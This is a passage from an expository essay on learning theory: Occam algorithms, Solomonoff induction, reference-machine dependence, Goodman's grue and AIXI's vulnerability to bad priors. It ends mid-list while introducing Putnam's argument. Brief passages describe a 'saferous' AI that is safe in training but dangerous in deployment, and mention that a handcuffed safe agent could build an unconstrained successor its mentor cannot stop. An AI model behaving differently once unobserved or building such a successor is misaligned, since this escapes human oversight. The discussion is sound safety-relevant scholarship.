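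*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) gives a deliberately convoluted example. It lists all rules in order and allows only those whose serial number is m^(m^m) for some prime m no greater than the number of examples. Most of these rules are extremely far down the list and look very complicated, yet the guarantee holds for them too. Calling them simple because "number m^(m^m)" is a short description brings back the problem of convenient codes, since 20-bit labels are enough to name the members of any set of a million rules.

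In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, Herrmann (2020) took the objection further by proving a similar theorem for a learner that searches only the most complex rules of a given size. He argues that if the original theorem justifies preferring simple rules, his theorem justifies preferring complex ones.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that such a learner is not well defined in general. A rule can have infinitely many, ever longer descriptions, so there may be no most complex rules to search. They add that a small set of rules is useful only if it contains the true rule or something close to it. A learner that starts with the shortest rules can raise the limit until the true rule is included, but one designed to start with the longest has no starting point. A comment on this exchange, added to the notebook that contains the baroque example,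 suggests that Herrmann's learners are well defined but depend on the choice of representation, as the original Occam algorithms do.

The two sides agree on the main issue. Keinath-Esmail and Louis deny that Occam algorithms show simple rules to be more credible, and value simplicity as a practical way to organise a search. They say any other discrete quantity with a lowest value could in principle be used instead. This seems right, and it fits the earlier point about shrinking weights. A search through an infinite list has to start somewhere, but that doesn't make the early entries more likely to be true.

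There is a better case for keeping whole classes of rules simple. Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2025) defends a preference for classes with low capacity, meaning those that can fit fewer different patterns. The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. It differs from both program length and the number of adjustable parameters. A class of a few extremely complicated rules has a low VC dimension, while the class of sine curves sin(αx) has an infinite one with only one parameter. If the VC dimension is finite, a large enough sample from any source ensures that a rule's error on the sample is probably close to its error on new cases, but no sample size ensures this for all sources if the dimension is infinite. A learner that wants this guarantee must therefore give up some fit for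 lower capacity. This reason for preferring simple classes holds even if the truth is complicated, but the learner still has to choose the classes.

### Short programs, best codes and flexible models

People use "Occam's razor" for at least three different procedures. Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more weight and averages the predictions of all of them. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed for practical statistics, the learner looks for the best code for the data. In the simplest version, the learner adds the bits needed to state a hypothesis to the bits needed to encode the data using that hypothesis, and keeps the hypothesis with the lowest total.

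The alternating sequence shows how averaging over hypotheses differs from choosing one. After five symbols, the coin hypothesis gives a shorter code than "repeat 01", at 11 bits against 12, so a learner that picks the shortest code gives the next symbol of the pattern a probability of 1/2. After seven symbols, "repeat 01" gives the shorter code, and the probability jumps to 1. Under a mixture of the two hypotheses, the probability rises more gradually, from 2/3 to 5/6. If the pattern then breaks, the mixture loses about 2.6 bits on that symbol, while the learner that chose the pattern has an infinite loss.

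Practical versions of MDL differ from Solomonoff's theory in other ways. Sterkenburg notes that they measure the complexity of a whole class of hypotheses instead of a single one, and that they don't fundamentally depend on computability. Rissanen described algorithmic complexity theory as only an inspiration. Sterkenburg's objections to the argument from convergence therefore don't apply directly to MDL.

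The Bayesian penalty on flexible models doesn't depend on a measure of length. Suppose ten tosses of a coin produce 5 heads, and we compare a model in which the coin is fair with one in which its bias is unknown and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the start. The fair-coin model gives 5 heads a probability of 252/1,024, or about 0.246. The flexible model gives each number of heads from 0 to 10 the same probability, 1/11, or about 0.091. The data therefore favour the fair-coin model by about 2.7 to 1, and if the two models started with equal weight, the fair-coin model now has 73% of the total weight.

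The flexible model does worse, even though it contains the fair coin as a special case, because it spreads its probability over many biases, most of which predict 5 heads poorly. With 9 heads, the same spread helps, and the data favour the flexible model by about 9 to 1.

The size of this penalty depends on the prior inside the flexible model, not on a preference for short programs. A coin with a fixed bias of 0.4987 takes longer to describe than a fair coin, but its advantage over the flexible model is practically the same, 2.7 to 1. If the flexible model allows only biases between 0.4 and 0.6, all equally probable, the fair coin's advantage falls to about 1.07 to 1.

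### Equal weights for theories

*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* proposes to get the preference for simplicity from this penalty alone. A hierarchical prior first divides its weight evenly among broad theories, and each theory then divides its share among its specific hypotheses. Ptolemaic astronomy, for example, is a theory that allows many particular sets of orbits. A complex theory is one with many hypotheses, so each of them gets a small share:

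prior weight of h = (weight of its theory) × (weight of h within the theory)

For the nineteen numbers, this gives the answer most people would expect. Suppose one theory says the unknown function is a straight line, and the other says it is any polynomial of degree three or less. Each theory gets half the weight, with no extra weight given to lines for being simpler. There are 361 lines and 130,321 polynomials, so the identity starts with 362 times the weight of g. After the three observations, one line and nineteen polynomials still fit, and the learner gives the answer 0 a probability of 362/380, or about 95%.

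The essay presents this as better motivated than Solomonoff's prior. It argues that when people call a theory simple, they mean that it posits few kinds of thing and uniform laws, not that it takes few symbols to write. It admits that equal weights are impossible if there are infinitely many theories, and that it is unclear what should count as a theory. For example, Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy could be two theories, or two versions of the single theory that planets move in circles. The author guesses that all reasonable ways of dividing up theories will still constrain our inferences a lot.

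In the nineteen-number world, that guess depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". If the equally small family of cubics that contains g replaces the lines as the first theory, g gets the 95% and the learner expects 9. If the lines, these cubics and the polynomials all count as theories, with a third of the weight each, the identity and g end up with about 49% each.

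## How the choice of programming language changes the predictions

Program length would break this tie in favour of the identity in any ordinary programming language, but not in one with g as a built-in command. Infinitely many languages could serve as the reference machine. The standard defence of Kolmogorov complexity is a theorem that limits how much this choice can matter.

### The invariance theorem

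Let U and V be two reference machines, and write K_U and K_V for complexity measured on each. Because U is universal, it has a translator for V, a self-delimiting string t that makes U treat whatever comes next as a program for V. If t is c bits long, then for every string x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

To prove this, we start with the shortest program for x on V, which has K_V(x) bits. Putting t in front of it gives a program for x on U with K_V(x) + c bits, so the shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that. V also has a translator for U, so the same argument works in the other direction. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the length of the longer translator, however long x is.

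A similar limit holds for the universal prior. Random input to U begins with the c-bit translator t with probability 2⁻ᶜ, and U then behaves like V with random input. Hence M_U(x) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × M_V(x), so the total log loss of M_U on any data exceeds that of M_V by at most c bits. If the translators in both directions are 100 bits long, the average losses over a million symbols differ by at most 0.0001 bits per symbol.

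### What the constant hides

A constant that is small compared with a million symbols can still change prior weights enormously. If the translators between two machines are each 100 bits long, switching machines can multiply or divide a hypothesis's weight of 2⁻ᴷ by up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If one hypothesis gains that much and another loses it, the odds between them change by a factor of 2²⁰⁰. Hutter expects translators between natural machines to have a reasonable length, but he counts 100 as reasonable, and perhaps even 2³⁰ (about a billion). He also accepts that predictions can be arbitrary when the data are shorter than a typical translator.

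One can easily build a universal machine that makes a particular strange prediction. Start with an ordinary universal machine V and define a machine U that reads the first ten bits of its input. If they are all 1s, U runs V on the rest. Otherwise, U prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. U is universal because it can run any program for V with ten 1s put in front. But random input has only a 1/1,024 chance of starting with ten 1s, so M_U gives almost all its probability to the sequence of ten 0s followed by endless 1s. After ten 0s, M_U gives another 0 a probability of at most 1/1,023.

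If the eleventh symbol is a 0, the strange sequence is ruled out. From then on M_U and M_V make identical predictions, and M_U has lost exactly ten bits more than M_V, consistent with the invariance theorem. But someone could equally have built a machine with the change after a million 0s. It would also have a ten-bit translator for V, because the number is built into the machine and no program has to encode it. Ebtekar and colleagues cite the more general result that universal priors can distribute probability arbitrarily over the strings of any fixed length.

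The constant matters little if the machines are chosen before the data, but it can matter a lot if the data come first. Sterkenburg points out that the complexities per symbol on two machines chosen in advance converge as the data grow, but that if the data are fixed first, the gap between two machines picked afterwards can be "literally anything". A scientist who already has a fixed body of evidence is choosing a machine after the data.

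### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman's riddle, published in 1955, raises the same problem in ordinary language. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they predict different colors for the next emerald.

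"Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions observation. Goodman answered that this depends on which words a speaker starts with. "Bleen" means blue if observed and green if not. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed and bleen if not, and would find "green" contrived.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies the riddle to program length. Let 0 stand for green and 1 for blue. In Python, a program that prints 0s forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten 0s and then 1s takes six, because it has to count. But suppose a language has a basic command that prints 0 the first ten times and 1 after that. Repeating this command takes two lines, and printing only 0s becomes the more complicated task. Neth calls machines of this kind "gruesome", and the machine U above is one. Unless we have a reason to reject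 such machines, Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe an AI safety version of the riddle. Suppose some condition holds throughout an AI system's training but stops once people use the system. Call a response "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in training is then also saferous, so the training data can't show whether the system has learned to give safe responses or saferous ones.

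### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the universal prior usually reply that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. Neth grants this for the sake of argument, and then shows that it conflicts with their reply to a different objection. The argument has five steps:

1. Different reference machines lead to different predictions from the same data, and the theory doesn't single out one machine as correct.
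2. Defenders reply that any two universal priors converge as data accumulate.
3. No algorithm can compute a universal prior, so no real learner can use one. Defenders reply that a learner can use a computable approximation.
4. Two computable approximations need not converge.
5. A defender who recommends approximations therefore loses the reply in step 2, while one who insists on convergence is left with a prior that nobody can use.

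Step 2 relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. It applies to two priors that assign zero probability to the same events, as universal priors do because each dominates the other. Each prior then assigns probability 1 to the outcome that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Probability 1 still allows exceptions, and Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of universal priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

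Step 4 uses Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument, which takes any computable prior p and constructs a computable sequence D such that p never gives the next symbol of D a probability above 1/2. Let a second prior, p′, put half its weight on D and the other half on p. For example, p′ could be the same approximation as p after a longer search that happened to find the program for D. Suppose the data follow D. After ten symbols, p′ has more than 99.9% of its weight on D and is almost certain of the next symbol, while p still gives that symbol at most 1/2. Their predictions will never converge, however much data they receive. p gives probability zero to the claim that the sequence will follow D forever, while p′ gives it a probability of nearly one.

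This outcome isn't remote under p′, which gave D a probability of at least 1/2 at the start. Neth draws on a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. By this theorem, if one prior gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give a positive probability to the two priors moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

A defender could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same possibilities. That would restore convergence, but only by excluding some computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was meant to avoid. They could also say that the learner's real prior is the incomputable one and that approximations are only tools for calculating with it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have a prior it could never compute, and even if it can, it acts on probabilities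 that come from the approximation.

The dilemma seems sound, but it is a bigger problem for the claim of universality than for practical learners. If two approximations both give a computable sequence a positive probability, they will both learn to predict it. They can disagree about it forever only if at least one of them gives it probability zero. Learners that share a large set of hypotheses should therefore eventually agree if one of those hypotheses is true. Relying on this means assuming that the world fits one of the shared hypotheses, which is the kind of assumption every other Bayesian makes.

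Rathmanner and Hutter defend approximating the universal prior by comparing it to chess. Searching every line of play to the end would give perfect moves. Nobody can do this, but chess programs do well by searching part of the way. However, a chess position has one correct value for deeper searches to approximate, whereas each reference machine sets a different standard for prediction. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some machine, namely one that runs only that predictor within the allowed time. The advice to approximate the universal prior therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone chooses a machine.

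### Adding background knowledge

Hutter replies that real learners have a lifetime of experience or the whole record of science to draw on, rather than just ten symbols, and should use it. The learner can put its background knowledge y on an extra input tape, so that hypotheses that are easy to describe given y get more weight, or it can treat y as the beginning of the data and predict what follows. In the second case, two machines with 100-bit translators can differ by at most 100 bits of total loss over the entire record, so most of their disagreement may occur before the new problem begins.

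The two methods can give very different predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a long history of 0s. A learner that treats it as earlier data becomes nearly certain that the next symbol is 0. A learner that has it on an extra tape starts afresh on the new data, so it gives a 1 at least some fixed positive probability, however long the history. Starting afresh gives a separate limit on regret for each new problem, but the limit on total regret then grows with the number of problems.

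Background knowledge helps against a machine with a strange prediction about the eleventh symbol, because the record already shows that the prediction was wrong. It doesn't help if the machine's strange behavior starts after the record ends. Suppose the record has a billion symbols, and let U do exactly what V does except that it swaps 0 and 1 in all output after the billionth symbol. M_U and M_V then give every part of the record the same probability, but for the next symbol, M_U gives 0 the probability that M_V gives 1.

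Requiring short translators wouldn't necessarily exclude this machine. A translator between U and V must encode where the swap begins, which takes roughly 40 bits by a bound in Hutter's paper. The rest is a short routine for swapping symbols, so the total could well be under the 100 bits he considers reasonable. Goodman's riddle is about all the evidence anyone has, so adding more only moves the point at which the hypotheses disagree.

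### Looking for a natural machine

Another reply is to allow only natural machines, those with a few simple basic commands. But it is hard to define "simple" without already having a machine. Choosing the machine with the shortest description doesn't solve this, because the length of a description depends on the machine that reads it. Each machine runs its own programs without a translator, so each can count as the simplest by its own measure. Hutter mentions a 2006 attempt by Markus Müller to make M unique, but twenty years later Sterkenburg still writes that the choice of machine is widely seen as a main challenge for the theory.

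If people could agree on a short list of natural machines, choosing among them would matter little. For example, a learner could take the equally weighted average of three machines' universal priors. The average is also a universal prior, and its total log loss would never exceed that of the best of the three by more than log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. But the list itself is hard to justify. Convergence can't justify it, since predictions based on gruesome machines converge too. Sterkenburg observes that arguments for a particular machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias, and suggests that discussing the bias directly would be more useful.

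### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues replace the search for absolute simplicity with accessibility, meaning how easily a learner can get something using what it already has, which they call its information vantage point. They measure accessibility by the length of the shortest pointer to the thing. The text of *Hamlet* has several possible pointers, the longest being the full text. A compressed file is shorter, but works only for a reader with the software to decompress it. A command that downloads the play is shorter still, but requires an internet connection. For a reader who has memorised the play or knows where to find a copy, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough.

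Having more text available doesn't always make a particular text easier to find. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that contains every possible 410-page book. It includes *Hamlet*, but directions to it would be about as long as the play itself, unless the librarians had put it in a place that was easy to describe.

The paper formalizes this idea by giving the reference machine a second input tape, called an oracle. The oracle, q, holds all the learner's information, such as copies of its own storage and of the World Wide Web. M^q(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its program is random and it can read q. A short program can now find a long one on the oracle and run it, so any software the learner has, including interpreters for other programming languages, gets substantial weight.

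Now compare M^q with a rival predictor whose code and stored data form a string p. Let M^{p,q} be the universal predictor that can read both p and q. The information that p adds about the data x is the number of bits by which reading p lowers the loss:

I(p : x | q) = log₂ [ M^{p,q}(x) ÷ M^q(x) ]

The main theorem states that, for any data and any rival,

log loss of M^q − log loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x | q) + a constant

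By dominance, a universal predictor that can read p gives x at least a fixed fraction of the probability the rival gives it. If the predictor can also read q, this fraction falls by at most a constant factor, because programs can ignore q. The rival's probability for x is therefore at most a constant times M^{p,q}(x). Dividing by M^q(x) and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. M^q will lose about 1,000 bits. A rival that stores the first 300 results in its code, and assigns probability 1/2 to heads on each later toss, loses only 700. Its advantage of 300 bits equals the information its code contains about the tosses. If another rival stores a million random bits unrelated to these tosses, an older kind of bound, based on the complexity of the rival's code, would limit its advantage only to about a million bits, while the new bound limits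 it to almost zero.

A second theorem limits how much of this information a program can create. If an r-bit program writes the rival's code using only q and random bits, the expected information about x in that code is at most r bits plus a constant. The paper assumes that engineers are physical processes that a computer could simulate. An engineer who starts with only the information in q could then build a much better predictor only by luck or by adding a lot of new information.

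For the nineteen numbers, this gives a reason to prefer the identity to g. Someone could easily write a method that selects the identity after seeing only that 4 maps to 4. Ebtekar and colleagues say that no method accessible to us would select g before seeing all three observations, because such a method would need to contain information equivalent to those observations.

### The machine inside the vantage point

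This approach still uses a reference machine. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the vantage point consists of the machine and the oracle together, and that a finite oracle can be built into a different machine. Their method is then ordinary Solomonoff induction on that second machine. The constants in their theorems also depend on the original machine. They propose that people agree on a minimal common machine, perhaps one accessible from physics, and keep their preferred languages in their own oracles.

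They add a reason for using one machine over another. A learner should use the machine that contains all its information, because no other machine it could realistically build will do much better. This is more specific than the advice Sterkenburg criticised, and engineers can act on it by giving a system more of their own knowledge. It also explains why two learners with different information may reasonably disagree.

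Ebtekar and colleagues' approach doesn't solve Goodman's riddle, because the theorem holds for every vantage point, including a gruesome one. A learner using the first gruesome machine expects a 1 after ten 0s, and the theorem guarantees only that it won't lose many more bits than a rival that expects a 0. Ebtekar and colleagues say they can't be sure M^q will predict accurately. Their approach requires choosing a description of what the learner has instead of a definition of simplicity. That is an improvement, since people can inspect a system's data and software, but it doesn't show that the learner's starting point suits the world.

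Neth's dilemma also remains. M^q is incomputable, and the paper presents it as an ideal for unlimited computation, in effect accepting that nobody can use it directly. Two laboratories with the same information could still choose different approximations and disagree forever on some sequences.

The guarantee also covers only log loss. If the score is the number of wrong guesses, M^q can get every symbol wrong on a diagonal sequence, which is built by making each symbol the opposite of M^q's guess. On the same sequence, either "always guess 0" or "always guess 1" would be right at least half the time, although neither rule contains any appreciable information about the sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such sequences occur naturally, since constructing one requires the incomputable M^q. They still consider this an important limitation, because a predictor can spread its probability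 over several outcomes, while many real decisions require committing to one action.

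## How a bad prior can mislead an agent permanently

A bad prior can mislead an agent permanently because the agent observes only the results of the actions it takes. A predictor observes the next symbol whatever it guessed, so the data can correct its prior. Suppose the left of two levers always gives a reward of 0.5 and the right always gives 1, but an agent's prior makes it almost certain that the right lever gives nothing. If it is certain enough, trying the right lever isn't worth the expected loss, so it keeps pulling the left one. It predicts the left lever's reward perfectly and never finds out that it was wrong about the right one.

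### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealised agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior over environments. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the latest action and everything before it. AIXI's mixture, ξ, averages all the environments a program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

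A policy is a rule for choosing an action after every possible history. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is

V(π, ν, h) = expected value of (1 − γ) × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards from then on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1, while a single reward of 1 on the next step has a value of 0.1. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in ξ. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this doesn't earn AIXI the most in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior.

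### The dogmatic prior

The guarantee is only as good as the prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, start with any computable policy π, such as "always pull the left lever", and define an environment ν that enforces it. While the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. After the agent's first departure from π, ν pays 0 forever. They then combine the two into a new mixture:

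ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. The new mixture is still universal because it contains ξ and so gives every environment a positive weight. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

Experience can't reduce the weight of ν while the agent obeys. For any history h in which the agent has followed π, ν(h) equals ξ(h) by construction, so Bayes' rule gives

posterior weight of ν = ½ξ(h) ÷ [½ξ(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)] = 1/(1 + ε)

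The history cancels out, so the weight on ν is the same after a million steps as at the start. Only a reward received after disobeying could refute ν, and the agent never receives one because it never disobeys.

If ε is 0.1, ν has a weight of about 0.909 and ξ has about 0.091. Disobeying earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most about 0.091. Obeying has the same value in both, since they agree for as long as the agent obeys. The agent therefore obeys whenever it expects π to earn more than 0.1, and a lever that gives a reward of 0.5 is easily enough to keep it obeying.

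The same prior does almost no harm to prediction. On any history in which the agent obeys, ξ′ gives the data 0.55 times the probability that ξ does, so its total log loss is only 0.86 bits higher, however long the history. As Hutter proved for AIXI, the agent's estimate of its own policy's value also converges to the true value while it follows that policy, but this isn't guaranteed for policies it doesn't follow.

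In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the policy π gets only every third bit right, AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π averages a reward of 1/3 per step, while random guessing would average 1/2.

### Scrambled actions and unprovable promises

The indifference prior works on an agent with a finite lifetime, meaning one that ignores all rewards after some step m. Its reference machine reads m random bits before the environment's program, one for each step of the agent's life. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions before passing the choice to the environment. If one action would have given a reward of 1 and the other 0, each now has an expected reward of 1/2. The agent can't learn from earlier steps whether its next action will be swapped, because each step has its own bit. All policies therefore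 have the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adds the Gödel prior, which disables AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl examines programs up to a fixed length, each of which outputs actions and an estimate of their minimum value. It accepts a program only if it finds a proof that these estimates are never too high, and then follows the accepted program with the highest estimate. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

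Leike's machine also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and would output an impossible promise of 2 if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the machine behaves like an ordinary one and the prior is unchanged. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore can't prove that any program's promises are sound, so it accepts none and has no action to take. AIXI doesn't rely on proofs, so this construction doesn't affect it.

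### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

In prediction, the invariance theorem implies that switching reference machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total log loss. No comparable theorem holds for AIXI's rewards, because switching to a machine that gives AIXI a dogmatic prior can make it imitate any computable policy as closely as one likes.

The same problem affects a well-known measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to score an agent by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

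intelligence of π = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν

The measure scores an agent by its value at the start, before any history. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but Leike and Hutter show how to choose a different universal prior that gives it a score close to zero. They take the first action AIXI would choose and define an environment that gives reward 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. If this environment has weight 0.99 and the ordinary mixture has the remaining 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with another action scores at least 0.99. Under another choice of prior, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

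Pareto optimality does not use weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy does. Suppose a rival does at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption.

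Hutter wrote in 2005, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Leike concludes that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the prior, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This criticism of AIXI as a universal standard seems right, but an AIXI with a sensible prior might still act very well.

### Are these priors too contrived to matter?

Leike and Hutter call the machines behind the dogmatic and indifference priors unnatural, and hope such examples will help people find natural ones. An ordinary machine also gives some weight to environments that punish departures from a particular policy, but it gives weight to environments that reward those departures too, and it hasn't been designed to reserve half the total weight for the punishing ones.

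This reply works well against the indifference prior. That prior's machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, so for an agent with a lifetime of a million steps, a translator from an ordinary machine takes about a million bits. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, its machine needs only 4 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs when ε is 0.1. In the other direction, the translator has to describe the ordinary machine, π and ε, which takes few bits if π is "do nothing". A rule that allowed only machines with short translators would therefore still allow some dogmatic machines.

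A natural machine wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Laurent Orseau proved that, for every universal prior, there are computable environments in which AIXI stays suboptimal forever. He called the cause the "good enough effect". Suppose a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the alternative leads to a long stretch without reward, which is longer the later the agent tries it. AIXI eventually stops trying the alternative. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards the alternative leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI has no data to distinguish the two environments, so in the second it also keeps choosing the familiar action and getting 0.5.

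In some worlds, an agent can recover from a bad prior. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if its prior covers only worlds with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and if it looks further ahead as time passes. Exploring such a world takes a limited time, which becomes a smaller share of the future the agent cares about. A universal prior also includes worlds where mistakes can't be undone, so the result doesn't apply to it.

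### Adding exploration

An agent can overcome a bad prior by exploring more than its expected rewards justify. The usual goal is asymptotic optimality, which means that the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero in every environment it considers possible. AIXI doesn't achieve this, but several modified agents do, in somewhat different senses.

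An agent using Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to the posterior weights, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. Under the dogmatic prior with ε at 0.1, the agent picks the punishing environment about ten times in eleven. The rest of the time it may pick one in which disobeying is rewarded, and a single positive reward after disobeying permanently rules out the punishing environment. Leike proved that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment in its class.

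The extra exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose there are 101 levers. The first gives a reward of 0.99, an unknown one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 pulls, an agent that stays with the first lever gets only 1 less than an agent that knows the best one. By Leike's estimate, Thompson sampling loses about 50, because it tries about half the other levers before it finds the right one.

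Knowledge-seeking agents ignore reward and choose the actions from which they expect to learn most, so they also learn about policies they aren't following. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, explores this way whenever the expected information gain is above a falling threshold, and otherwise acts like AIXI. Its shortfall relative to the optimal policy goes to zero on average over time, if the distance it looks ahead grows slowly enough. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq's shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, if it looks only a limited distance ahead.

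Optimistic agents act on the most favourable hypothesis the data still allow, so they keep testing promising options until the results disappoint. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) reports that optimism achieves asymptotic optimality on average over time, but only in a restricted set of environments.

The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), called AIQI, explores by taking random actions at a fixed rate. Otherwise, it takes the action it predicts will bring the highest total reward, without modelling its environment. With suitable settings, its shortfall eventually stays below any chosen positive level, with probability 1. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include a correct account of the rewards its own behaviour will bring, which is hard to arrange because that behaviour depends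 on the hypotheses.

Self-prediction is also central to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, whose agents treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior gives it more weight, and each agent then treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Two copies of such an agent can therefore cooperate in games where the standard game-theoretic choice is betrayal. The paper proves that these agents come close to policies that are best given their own beliefs. But those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agents never take, so self-prediction alone wouldn't get an agent to try the second lever.

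### When mistakes are permanent

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent in a trap where every action gives zero reward counts as optimal. Suppose one of two buttons leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent has no clue which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Any rule for choosing a button does badly in one of the two possible worlds, and nothing the agent does later can make up for it.

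Cohen and colleagues prove that thorough exploration makes such outcomes hard to avoid. Their theorem concerns agents whose shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. It assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn close to the maximum reward forever. Then, for any event, either the event eventually happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. The agent has to keep trying everything, because in some computable environment, something it stopped trying would later have led to more reward. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated". An advanced agent in the real world that couldn't destroy itself would also have lost many other abilities.

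Leike shows that exploration is much safer where agents can recover from mistakes. If recovery becomes easy enough over time, and the discounting meets some mild conditions, the total reward that Thompson sampling loses grows more slowly than the number of steps. In other environments, an agent may never correct a bad prior unless it explores, and exploring may destroy the agent.

### Learning from a mentor

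An agent can avoid this problem if it has access to safe outside advice. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to it. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen. They assume that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Given this, the agent's total loss compared with the mentor and its number of requests both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even if some errors are permanent.

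*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses much the same mechanism as the dogmatic prior, but for safety. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. If it assigns probability p to a penalty of −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 99, a probability of 2% lowers this bound to −1, the level at which the agent hands control to a mentor.

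The data can't rule out a penalty for something that has never happened. The universal prior includes programs that pay normal rewards until some event first occurs and −L ever after. If the event has a short description, so does the program, and it keeps a substantial weight. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never trigger an event E before a mentor does, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

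where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required. The mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. It does about as well as the best mentor, or better, on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps.

Here the mentors' behaviour replaces the dogmatic prior's arbitrary policy, so the agent's safety depends on how good the mentors are. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may avoid achieving things its mentors can't. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it could build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Like AIXI, the agent is incomputable.

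## The limits that computation places on universal prediction

No computer can run AIXI, or any other agent that relies on the universal prior, because no program can compute that prior. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every predictor a computer can run fails to learn some sequence that a computer can generate.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to write down a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg presents the argument as a conflict between two conditions on a universal predictor p:

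1. p learns every computable sequence, so that its probability for the correct next symbol approaches 1.
2. p is itself computable.

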